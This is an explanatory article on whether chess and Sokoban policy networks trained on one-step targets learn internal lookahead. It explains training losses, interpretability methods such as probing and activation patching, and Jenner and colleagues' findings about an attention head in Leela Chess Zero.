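# Learned lookahead in networks trained on one-step policy targets

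## Background: policy networks, the two games and the tests

A neural network has learned lookahead if it uses possible future moves to choose its current one, without having been programmed to do so. The question is whether a network whose training scores only its next move also learns to compute what may follow. Most of the evidence comes from two games, chess and Sokoban. The chess network is part of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela). Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

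A network might plausibly learn to look ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, point out that strong human players and hand-written chess programs reason about moves they will make later. A network might instead learn rules of thumb about the current position. For instance, a knight that attacks two pieces at once often wins one of them, and a network could learn to spot that pattern from its geometry alone. Earlier research gives some reason to expect rules of thumb, because it found that residual networks, a broad family that includes Leela's, tend to add up the results of many shallow computations. A large enough stock of rules might also produce strong play, so researchers have to examine the network's internal computation to tell whether it looks ahead.

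### Inside a policy network

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, applies a nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with the input, so researchers look in them for anything the network has computed about a particular position. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

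A policy network takes a situation and outputs a probability for each possible next action. It first computes a raw score for each action, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Leela computes a logit for each pair of a source square, which the piece leaves, and a target square, where it lands. Many game-playing networks also output a value, which estimates how the game will end. Leela's value output gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Two small sections at the end of the network, the policy head and the value head, produce the two outputs and share the rest of the network.

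That main body is a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each position in its input. In a language model, each position holds a token (a word or a piece of one), while in Leela each position is one of the 64 squares of the board. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, each layer adds its results to a running total at every position, called the residual stream. This lets an early result persist until a later layer uses it.

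Two kinds of component add to the activations. A multi-layer perceptron works on each position separately. An attention head, which is unrelated to the policy head, moves information between positions. It computes a weight for every pair of positions, and each position receives a mixture of information from all the positions in proportion to those weights. A single head in Leela has 64 × 64 = 4,096 such weights. One of them might determine how much information g6 receives from h4. This layout lets experimenters alter the activations on one square and leave the other 63 alone, or cut the connection between two squares in one head.

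### Tree search outside the network

A chess engine of this type does not normally play the network's first choice. It combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a separate program that explores lines of play. In AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that served as the model for Leela, the search calls the network again and again to evaluate positions and revise its choice of move, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets out the loop. The program stores a tree of positions, with the current position at the root and legal moves as branches. Each round starts at the root and follows one branch after another until it reaches a position that the tree has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position. Its value output travels back along the path and updates the average score of every position on the way, while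 its policy output gives each new branch a starting probability. At every fork the program follows the branch with the highest

Q + c × P × √N_total / (1 + N),

where Q is the branch's average score so far, P the probability from the policy, N the number of visits to the branch, N_total the number of visits to the position above it, and c a constant. Q favours moves that have turned out well. The other term favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability and which the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as visits to a branch mount up. After a set number of rounds the engine plays the move with the most visits.

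MCTS is lookahead that programmers wrote by hand, so its presence in a chess engine is not evidence of learned lookahead. Jenner and colleagues switch it off in their chess experiments and use only the policy network, with one forward pass for each position. Leela's software offers the same setup as its "policyhead" mode, which evaluates one position and returns the move with the highest policy value, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Overview*. Without MCTS, any lookahead must happen between the network's first and last layers.

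### The two games

Chess players usually count a turn by White and a turn by Black together as one move. Jenner and colleagues use "move" for a single player's turn, which chess programmers call a ply, and all the chess results below follow that convention. The 1st move is the one the network has to choose now, the 2nd is the opponent's reply, and the 3rd is the player's own next move. The principal variation is the best line of play for both sides from a given position. In one puzzle from the study, White moves a knight to g6 (1st move), a black pawn has to capture it (2nd), and White's rook gives checkmate on h4 (3rd), which is the only justification for giving up the knight.

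Sokoban is a one-player game on a grid of walls and floor, with some boxes and an equal number of target squares. The player moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. The level ends when every box is on a target. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which supplies much of the Sokoban evidence, uses 8 × 8 boards with four boxes.

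Sokoban tests planning because the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there for good. A push that looks sensible, such as one onto the nearest target, can block the only corridor to another target, and the player may not notice the problem until many moves later. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives this irreversibility as the reason human players have to plan ahead. Its experiments used a new level for each attempt so that an agent could not rely on memorised solutions. When generalised to boards of any size, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists know no efficient general method for solving PSPACE-complete problems.

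The Sokoban agents are model-free. They learn by reinforcement, that is, by trial and reward, without being given or explicitly taught a model of how the board changes after a move. MuZero, another DeepMind system, learns such a model and runs MCTS on it. A model-free agent that plans must have developed its own way of predicting consequences. Unlike Leela's network, the agent that Bush and colleagues studied is recurrent, meaning that it carries a memory from one step to the next. It also performs several rounds of computation before each move. Its activations form an 8 × 8 grid that matches the board, so we can ask what the network stores at a given square in Sokoban too.

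### Lookahead, search and planning

Lookahead has the weakest requirements of these three terms. A network looks ahead if it uses internal representations of possible future moves, or of their consequences, to choose the current move. Erik Jenner told Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that his team would ideally have found a clear search tree inside the network but had to settle for this broader notion. Very different calculations fit the definition. A network might start from an attractive checkmate two turns away and work out what would prepare it, or it might go through the currently available moves one by one and assess each by its best follow-up. The published chess experiments do not distinguish between the two.

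Search is lookahead that compares several lines of play. MCTS is the standard example. A network that followed a single line, however long, would be looking ahead without searching. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela's network compares lines.

Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate them by predicting their consequences. And the plans must influence what it does. The second condition excludes an agent that runs through a habitual sequence regardless of where it leads, and the third excludes one whose predictions do not affect its actions. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit model of the environment, which would have ruled out model-free agents. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and accept any method of prediction. Their definition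 is therefore broad, but the evaluation condition is still demanding and is the hardest of the three to check from outside.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced this type of agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* and looked for three behavioural signs of planning: success on unfamiliar levels of a game with irreversible moves, efficient learning from limited data, and better results with extra time to compute. Bush and colleagues accept these as signs but object that another mechanism, such as a complicated set of learned rules of thumb, might produce the same behaviour. Their objection is the reason for examining activations.

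### Four tests

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching tool for people outside the field. It divides methods for studying a network into those that read its internal state and those that change it. Probing reads the state, and a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations. Activation patching, ablation and steering change the state and measure the effect on the output, so a successful intervention shows that the altered activations matter to the output.

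**Probing.** Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the tense of a sentence. She runs the model on thousands of sentences labelled "past" or "present", records the activations at some layer, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from them. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. If this probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the tense in an easily extracted form.

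A probe may compute the answer itself, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and running comparisons that show how much a probe can do unaided. One comparison is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Another is to train it on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise.

Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts objects. In its final layers, probes could read the count with more than 90% accuracy from the activations for the parts of the image that contained objects, but replacing those activations no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet replacing the activations could change the answer. So a weak probe result does not show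 that the activations have no effect on the answer.

**Activation patching** uses two inputs that differ in one chosen respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the unfinished sentences "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the network on the Louvre sentence and saves its activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, replaces the activation at one place in the network with the saved one, and lets the forward pass continue. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that place carried information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where this information is at each stage. The test can't detect information the two sentences share, such as the fact that both are in English, so what the experiment can find depends on the choice of the second input.

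Copying activations from an altered input into a run on the original input tests which components are necessary for the network's answer, while copying in the other direction tests which are sufficient to restore it. A component can be sufficient without being necessary, because if two components each suffice on their own, corrupting one of them may change nothing. The chess experiments copy from a slightly altered board into the run on the original board, so they test necessity.

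**Ablation** sets a component or connection to zero. If zeroing an activation spoils the answer in the Colosseum example, the activation may have carried the landmark, but it may equally have carried the language or the general topic. Zero may also be a value that never occurs in normal operation, in which case some of the damage is an artefact. Ablation is more informative when the target is smaller. Zeroing one attention weight stops one position from drawing on one other position through that head, and the experimenter can compare the effect with that of zeroing other weights.

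Networks sometimes compensate for the loss of a component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when the usual one fails, and cite a case in which the backups made up about 70% of the missing effect. A small measured effect can therefore understate a component's normal role.

In **steering**, the experimenter adds a chosen direction to the activations instead of removing something. For example, one can average the activations over requests that a chatbot refuses, subtract the average over requests that it answers, and add the difference while the chatbot processes a harmless question. Barez and colleagues report that such interventions strongly affect how often models refuse. They also caution that a direction may shift several things at once and may fail on other kinds of input, so successful steering is evidence that the direction influences behavior but does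 not fully explain that behavior.

A trained probe can also supply the direction, as in the Sokoban experiments, but steering with that direction may not work. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted purely for accuracy read their target well from a small transformer but gave directions that failed as interventions, even when the training data covered every case. Successful steering with a probe's direction therefore provides evidence that the probe's accuracy alone does not.

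Probes and interventions have opposite weaknesses as evidence of lookahead, as Jenner explained to Filan. A probe for a future move clearly concerns that move, but what it detects may not affect the network's decision. An intervention shows an effect on the decision, but it takes further argument to establish that the intervention acted on a future move rather than on a square that mattered for some other reason.

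### Reading effect sizes in log-odds

The chess experiments measure an intervention's effect by how far it lowers the log-odds of the correct move. If a move has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A fall of 1.88 in log-odds divides the odds by e^1.88, or about 6.6. For a move that starts at a probability of 50%, the odds drop from 1 to about 0.15, and the probability drops to about 13%.

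This scale suits networks that output logits, because lowering one move's logit while leaving the others unchanged lowers its log-odds by the same amount. The effect on the move's probability depends on its starting value. A fall of 1.88 in log-odds takes a move from 90% to 58%, but from 99% only to 94%, and the network would still play the move in both cases. The average fall in log-odds therefore does not show how often an intervention changed the network's choice.

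## What a one-step target is and how much of the future it contains

A one-step target scores only the network's output for the current step. The label for that step can still depend on events many moves later, because the one-step limit applies to the loss, the number that training reduces, and not to how the label was produced. Four training signals can seem to concern only the current step but differ greatly in how much of the future they contain: imitation of a recorded move, imitation of a search's output, a policy gradient weighted by discounted future reward, and reward for the current step alone.

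In the formulas below, s is the situation, a is an action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy network gives to a in s. Training uses gradient descent, which calculates how the loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

### Imitating a recorded move

The simplest training data consist of positions paired with the move that somebody played, a*. The loss for one position is

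L = −ln π(a* | s).

A network that gives the recorded move a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. At 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 1 it is zero. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a model trained to predict the moves in fast games between people on Lichess. The model also receives both players' ratings. In 57.1% of test positions, it picks the move that the person played.

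A label that records a player's move reflects only as much of the future as the player considered. For example, the label depends on a checkmate two turns later if a strong player gives up a knight to reach it, but not if a weaker player overlooks the mate and plays another move. Language models learn to predict the next word with the same loss formula, but their errors on later words also adjust the computation at earlier ones.

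### Imitating a search: Leela's visit counts

Leela's policy network learns from the output of MCTS. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the procedure. The engine plays games against itself and uses MCTS to choose every move. For each position in those games, the label is the share of visits that each available move received. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, give a general form of this label, where N(a) is the number of visits to move a:

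T(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ).

The constant τ is called the temperature. At τ = 1 the label is the plain share of visits, and lower values concentrate it on the most visited move. The loss is the cross-entropy between the label and the network's prediction:

L = −Σ_a T(a) ln π(a | s).

Here is an invented example. Suppose the search spends 800 visits on three legal moves, 600 on A, 150 on B and 50 on C. The target is then 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. If the network predicts 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15, its loss is

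−(0.75 ln 0.25 + 0.1875 ln 0.60 + 0.0625 ln 0.15) ≈ 1.25.

A perfect prediction would still have a loss of about 0.70, the entropy of the target. Training can remove only the remaining 0.55, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and prediction. With a softmax output, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the prediction minus the target: −0.50 for A, about +0.41 for B and about +0.09 for C. A training step therefore raises A's logit and lowers the other two.

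Suppose B is a natural-looking capture, while A gives up a piece to force checkmate on the player's next turn. At first the search mostly visits B, because the policy favours it. Once the search reaches the checkmate below A, A's average score rises and A gets most of the later visits. The resulting label is three numbers that depend on the checkmate. It doesn't include the opponent's reply or the mating move, and the loss never scores a prediction of either.

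Visit shares are an imperfect measure of how good a move is because they depend partly on the policy's own preferences, which steer the search. Miłosz and colleagues call them "only a noisy proxy" for the best move when the network plays without search. They also point out that the training games come from play with search, while a network playing alone is weaker and gets into different positions.

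In AlphaZero's training, the network and the search improve together. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* explains that games played with search are slightly better than those already in the training data. These new games gradually replace the older ones, and the network trained on the new games then guides the next round of searches. Over many rounds, the labels can come to reflect consequences that no search guided by an early network would have reached.

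The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from the searches of an earlier model rather than in such a loop, so its own choices did not affect the positions or labels in that training. The researchers then trained it a little further so that it would play equally well without the past positions that Leela's networks normally receive. They needed this because their patching experiments alter the current board, and inventing a matching history for each altered board would have been difficult.

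The training horizon is how far into the future the loss or reward counts consequences, which is separate from the information in a label. Leela's policy loss has a training horizon of one move, because nothing that happens after the network's choice enters the calculation. If the network prefers a move that would lose the game ten moves later, the loss reflects this only if the search found the problem and gave its visits to other moves.

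Leela also has a value head, which learns to predict the final result of the game. All the mechanisms that Jenner and colleagues found are in the main body of the network, which the value head shares with the policy head. The policy target alone may therefore not account for the lookahead they report.

### Labels from Stockfish's evaluations

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network on labels from Stockfish 16, a very strong engine that relies on extensive search. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games people played on Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning.

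Their main network, a transformer with 270 million weights, predicts the value of a given move. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and spread each label slightly over the bins next to Stockfish's estimate. With q(z) as the label's weight on bin z and P(z | s, a) as the network's prediction, the loss is

L = −Σ_z q(z) ln P(z | s, a).

To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value. The team also trained networks to predict the value of a position. With these networks, the program tries every legal move and picks the one that leads to the position with the lowest predicted value for the opponent, so the programmers supplied one move of lookahead.

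A further version, called behavioural cloning, predicts Stockfish's preferred move directly. Its loss is −ln P(a_SF | s), where a_SF is that move. The same formula is used for imitating any recorded move, but here the recorded move comes from a search. A loss's formula therefore does not show how much of the future its labels contain.

The network's training labels also omit the distance to a forced checkmate. When Stockfish found one, Ruoss and colleagues recorded a value of 100% regardless of how many moves it would take.

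The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues avoid that description because the same network was rated only 2299 in a tournament against other engines, and nobody has tested networks of this kind at classical time limits. Either rating indicates strong play without searching through lines of play.

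### Discounted future reward: the Sokoban agents

A reinforcement learning agent has no label for the right action. Training instead makes it more likely to repeat actions that turned out well. Guez and colleagues measure how well an action at step t turned out by the return,

G_t = R_t + γ R_(t+1) + γ² R_(t+2) + …,

where R_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. The loss for the policy is

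L_t = −(G_t − v_t) ln π(a_t | h_t).

Here a_t is the action the agent took, h_t is everything it has observed so far, and v_t is its estimate of the return. Training treats the difference in brackets as a fixed weight. This method is called actor-critic learning because the policy is the actor and the value estimate, which the agent learns at the same time, is the critic. If the critic estimates a return of 5 and the actual return is 7, the weight is +2 and training makes the action more likely. If the actual return is 4, the weight is −1 and training makes the action less likely.

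Apart from the weight, this is the loss for imitating a recorded move, applied to the agent's own action. It scores one output at a time, but the weight is the sum of the rewards that came after that action.

In the Sokoban experiments of Guez and colleagues, the agent received +10 for completing a level, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.01 for every step, with a discount factor of 0.97. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used the same rewards and discount except for a larger step penalty of −0.1. Bush and colleagues examined an agent trained in a similar setup.

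The median solution in the main set of training levels takes 30 steps, according to Taufeeque and colleagues. A reward loses half its value roughly every 23 steps, so a reward 30 steps away counts for 0.97^30, or about 40%, of its full value. The bonus of 10 for finishing the level is therefore worth about 4.0 at the start. The discounted penalties for those 30 steps add up to about 2.0 at −0.1 per step, or 0.2 at −0.01. Even with the larger penalty, finishing the level is worth about 2.0 at the start, plus whatever the agent earns for placing boxes.

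This signal reflects rewards many steps ahead, although the agent outputs one action at a time. Pushing a box onto the nearest target gives an immediate reward of 1, but if the box then blocks the only corridor to another target, the agent can never finish. It incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step until time runs out after about 100 steps. After discounting, these penalties add up to roughly 3, for a total return of about −2. A different push that gives no immediate reward but leads to a solution in 30 steps has a return of about +2. (Both totals leave out the rewards for other boxes.) Training on the return therefore strongly favours the second push.

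In practice, the agents learn from segments of 20 steps, and the critic estimates the reward that comes after each segment. A reward 30 steps away therefore affects the current action only through the critic, which must first learn that certain positions tend to lead to a solution. Training also traces errors back through the agent's memory, so an error at one step can change what the agent learns to compute and store up to 20 steps earlier. This gives the Sokoban agents a direct incentive to prepare for later decisions, which Leela's network lacks because it handles each position separately.

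The same kind of signal works in chess. Miłosz and colleagues took a Leela network that had learned from visit counts and trained it further on games against itself, without any search. They weighted each move by

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s),

where v(s) is the network's estimate of the expected score for the player to move, counting a draw as half a win, and s′ is the position after the move. Subtracting v(s′) from 1 converts the opponent's expected score into the player's. If v(s) is 0.50 and v(s′) is 0.40, the move has a weight of +0.10. This formula looks only one move ahead, but v estimates the result of the whole game, so the training horizon reaches to the end.

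The objectives a network learns may differ from its reward terms. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that how strongly the Sokoban agent represents a plan does not reflect the step penalty. The agent usually chooses shorter paths, but for another reason.

### Reward for the current step alone

Setting the discount factor to zero removes every later reward from the return. With R_t in place of G_t, the loss becomes

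L_t = −(R_t − v_t) ln π(a_t | h_t).

In Sokoban, the push that blocks the corridor now earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the patient push earns −0.1, so training would always favour the blocking push. The bonus for finishing would affect only the last push, and an agent would gain nothing by working out whether a level was still solvable. Neither Leela nor the Sokoban agents learned from this signal.

A training target can depend on the future even when the discount is zero. Suppose a trainer rewarded each chess move immediately with Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances. The loss would count only the current reward, but that reward would depend on the engine's search over possible later moves. For the target to exclude the future, the reward must also depend only on what has already happened, as it does in Sokoban.

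### How a one-step loss can produce lookahead

Leela's policy loss never scores predictions about later moves. The argument that training on it would still produce internal representations of later moves has four premises.

1. **The right label depends on the future.** In the invented example, A receives 75% of the visits because it leads to checkmate. Move one defending piece so that the mate no longer works, and most of those visits would go elsewhere. Two boards can look almost the same and have very different labels.

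2. **The network can't memorise the labels.** Nearly every chess game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions that Ruoss and colleagues used for testing also occurred in their training data, yet their largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. In Sokoban, Guez and colleagues trained on 900,000 levels and tested on 100,000 others. Their best agent solved 99% of the new levels.

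3. **Computing ahead lowers the present loss.** A network that judges the invented position by appearance might favour the capture and have a loss of 1.25. If it also computes that the sacrifice leads to mate, it can shift probability to A and bring the loss closer to 0.70. The improvement shows up in the score for the current move, and the loss contains no charge for computing further ahead.

4. **The network can carry out such a computation, and gradient descent can find it.** The weights must be able to represent the relevant future moves and pass the result on to the output. Training must also be able to get there through small changes that each reduce the loss.

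If all four hold, training on a one-step loss can produce lookahead because it helps the network predict the current label. The same reasoning applies to Sokoban, with the return replacing the label, because an agent that works out which pushes will block a corridor can choose a better move now. The argument does not determine how far ahead a network will compute. The label may depend on a line of 20 moves while the network computes only three of them.

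The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, because a network has a fixed amount of computation for each move. The Leela network has 15 layers. The main agent of Taufeeque and colleagues has three recurrent layers that run three times per step, which gives it nine layers of computation in sequence, plus its memory from earlier steps. A search can evaluate hundreds of positions before choosing a move. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's policy network solved 88.6% of puzzles alone and 99.6% with 400 rounds of MCTS. Their largest network also fell short of the Stockfish setting that supplied its labels, which solved 99.8%. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million weights raised its score by 5.6 percentage points, but doubling it to 270 million added only 0.9. They conclude that perfect imitation of the search remains out of reach and may require a different design or better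 training. These gaps limit how much of the search a network can have learned, but a network that looks a few moves ahead could still have them.

Gradient descent may also fail to find a computation that the network could perform. Representing the 3rd move is of little use until another part of the network uses it to choose the 1st, and that part has nothing to use until the representation exists. Gradient descent can learn the two together only if partial versions of them already improve the network's predictions.

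The third premise can also fail if simpler rules of thumb lower the loss almost as much. Training averages the loss over all positions, and in many of them a good move follows from familiar patterns. Suppose positions like the invented one made up 1 in 200 of the training data. Removing the entire avoidable loss of 0.55 in those positions would lower the average by less than 0.003. The same weights might lower it more by encoding a better rule about king safety. A label that depends on the future therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will answer correctly. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's training procedure would have strongly favoured the right move on many puzzles that the network gets wrong.

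A network that had learned enough mating patterns might give A the same probability as a network that had calculated the mate. Both would have the same loss on that position, so we cannot tell from the loss which kind of computation training has produced.

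## Leela Chess Zero: evidence that it uses a move two turns ahead

Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela looks ahead by examining its activations while it solved chess puzzles. They found that its choice of the current move often depends on information about its own next move, the third move of the line. Most later research on lookahead in Leela starts from this study.

The running example is a puzzle in which White gives up a knight on g6 so that a rook can move from d4 to h4 and give checkmate. If Leela chooses the sacrifice because it has found the mate, some of its activations should contain information about the rook's move to h4, and altering them should make Leela less likely to play the knight move.

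### One set of activations for each square

The study used a version of Leela called T82, the strongest network that the Leela project officially supported when the research began. T82 has 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads. Jenner and colleagues report that it has 109 million weights, while Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million for the same network. A bot that played the moves of a slightly smaller Leela network, without any search, reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

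The residual stream holds a list of 768 numbers for each square. The input for a square such as h4 records which type of piece, if any, stands there. It also marks every square that some type of piece could reach from h4 in one move, so Leela doesn't have to learn which squares are connected by a move. Attention then lets any square receive information from any other, whereas a word in most language models can draw only on the words before it.

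After the last layer, the policy head computes two further lists for each square, one for its role as a source and one for its role as a target. The logit for a move from square s to square t is

logit(s → t) = S_s · T_t,

where S_s is the source list of s and T_t is the target list of t. The dot means that the head multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The logit for the knight's move therefore depends only on the final activations of the knight's present square and of g6.

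Because of this design, all the information for or against the knight's move has to be on those two squares by the last layer. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that Leela also stores information about a later move on that move's own squares, which are d4 and h4 in the example. Without such a guess, they would have had to search 64 × 768 numbers in each of 15 layers, about 737,000 in all.

Many other chess networks, unlike Leela, don't have tokens that correspond to squares, so an experimenter can't simply alter the activations for h4. Monroe and colleagues, who developed the architecture behind Leela's transformers, contrast it with two such networks, both earlier models of human play. Allie receives a game as a sequence of moves, and the transformer in Maia-2 uses the output channels of an image-processing network as its tokens.

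### Choosing the puzzles

In many positions, a player can choose a good move without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions in which calculation should matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, which a program had extracted from games between people. Each puzzle has a single winning move and a principal variation at least three moves long.

The first experiments on such puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects. Jenner suspects, in a post about the project, that many of the puzzles were still easy to solve by pattern matching. The team therefore brought in a much weaker Leela network, Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 weights. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

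- The weak network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation. This removed puzzles with an obvious solution.
- Leela gave at least 50% to each of those moves. When Leela solves a puzzle, the researchers know which line to look for in its activations. When it fails, it might be following any of a large number of wrong lines.
- The weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply. If the opponent had two good replies, the player's next move would depend on which one came, and there would be no single 3rd move to look for.

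About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The researchers set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them based on later results. None of the conditions uses Leela's internal activations, so the filter didn't select puzzles for showing the effects the study later reported.

The filter raised the share of puzzles in which the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. This happens when the player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it, as on g6 in the example. The weak network is probably especially bad at sacrifices, so the filter kept a larger share of them. The effects in the study are generally much stronger in the same-square puzzles than in the other 17%. Leela may have components that specialise in sacrifices, in which case the averages overstate how much the same mechanisms contribute in other puzzles.

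Puzzles are also unlike ordinary positions. Jenner says in a comment on his post that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. The study therefore explains Leela's advantage over a weaker network in difficult tactics better than it explains Leela's usual play.

### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching needs a second board for each puzzle. If the two boards differed greatly, most activations would change and the test would reveal little about lookahead in particular. The researchers wanted a small change to the board that ruins the winning move for a reason too subtle to catch with a simple rule of thumb.

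A program generated the candidates. It added a pawn to an empty square, removed a pawn, or moved some other piece to an empty square, making one change at a time. For a typical puzzle this produced a few hundred legal boards, which then had to pass three checks:

- Leela's probability for the original solution had to fall below 10%. If the move remained good on the altered board, there would be no reason to expect patching to have an effect.
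- The weak network's log-odds for that move could fall by no more than 0.2. This excluded obvious refutations, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece lands.
- The change could not make the position much better for the player. Otherwise the solution might lose its appeal only because the program had, for instance, put the enemy queen where the player could take it.

Of the boards that passed, the program picked the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. In the knight puzzle, the altered board differs from the original at h6. This square is on the same file as h4, so a piece there can block the rook's check.

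The researchers then ran the network on the original board, replacing its activations with those from the altered board for one square in one layer at a time, and measured how much the log-odds of the correct move fell.

In the knight puzzle, the most important square is h6 in an early layer, h4 in a middle layer and g6 in a late layer. The averages over all the puzzles follow the same sequence, from the altered square to the 3rd-move target and then to the 1st-move target. The start and end of this sequence follow from the setup. The two inputs differ only at the altered square, so it has to matter in the early layers. The 1st-move target has to matter in the late layers because the policy head computes the move's logit partly from that square.

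Patching the 3rd-move target at layer 10 lowers the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%, although nothing in the network's design requires that square to matter in the intermediate layers. For comparison, the researchers excluded the altered square and the two targets, found the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle, and averaged those maxima. The result was 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. The 3rd-move target has more than three times that effect, even though the comparison uses the most important of the 61 squares in every puzzle.

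In the knight puzzle, the input for h4 is the same on both boards. If its activations differ by layer 10, the difference must have come from h6, directly or through other squares. Information about h6 has therefore reached h4, and Leela's preference for the knight move depends on the resulting activations there. We would expect this if the network computes at h4 whether the rook can give mate there, but the experiment does not show how it does so. A reader of Jenner's post objected that a network that had only learned to recognise this type of sacrifice would also need information about h4.

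Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show no effect, even after the filtering. His team examined some of these by hand and could often find a reason, but he conceded that such explanations might not convince readers. In other puzzles, the effect was often large. A small intervention could reduce the probability of Leela's top move from 50% or 60% to about 10%.

Patching the squares of the 2nd move, the opponent's reply, had no comparable effect. Patching can't separate the effects of the 1st and 2nd moves when they land on the same square, but the 2nd move's target square was not especially important in the other puzzles either. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, and hiding the opponent's best reply from the network would not make the player's 1st move look worse.

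Patching may also have missed the opponent's reply because it detects only information that differs between the two boards. In the knight puzzle, Black's pawn can take on g6 whether or not there is a piece on h6, so the activations for this capture may be nearly the same in both runs. Jenner also mentions an attention head that seemed to attend to the opponent's likely moves, which his team did not investigate in detail. The missing effect is therefore only weak evidence that Leela ignores the reply. The researchers also don't know why Leela seems to store information mainly on a move's target square rather than its source square.

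### An attention head that links the 3rd move to the 1st

The policy head uses only two squares to compute the logit of the knight's move, so information on h4 can affect that move only if it reaches one of them. Only attention heads carry information between squares, so Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 heads, one at a time. Patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

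Jenner and colleagues then looked at which squares this head connects. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the 3rd-move target to the 1st-move target. In the knight puzzle, this is the weight from h4 to g6. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one, although this happens within one forward pass.

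The researchers then set this one attention weight to zero and left the rest of the network alone. In over a tenth of the puzzles, the correct move's log-odds fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 takes a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Such a large effect from one weight is striking because the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position.

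The head's location in layer 12 also fits the patching results. The 3rd-move target matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st-move target dominates after layer 12. A head that copies information from the 3rd-move target to the 1st-move target in layer 12 would help produce this shift.

The result depends on the type of puzzle. In the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the 1st move, zeroing the other 4,095 weights in L12H12 did more damage than zeroing the single one. The researchers also tested whether the head sends the information to the 2nd-move target in these puzzles, but cutting that connection had an even smaller effect. L12H12 may have a different function there. The evidence that it links the 3rd move to the 1st comes from puzzles in which both sides move to the same square, and the large effects appear in only a minority of the full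 set. Other heads may carry similar information in the remaining puzzles, so Jenner and colleagues present L12H12 as one mechanism among several.

### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

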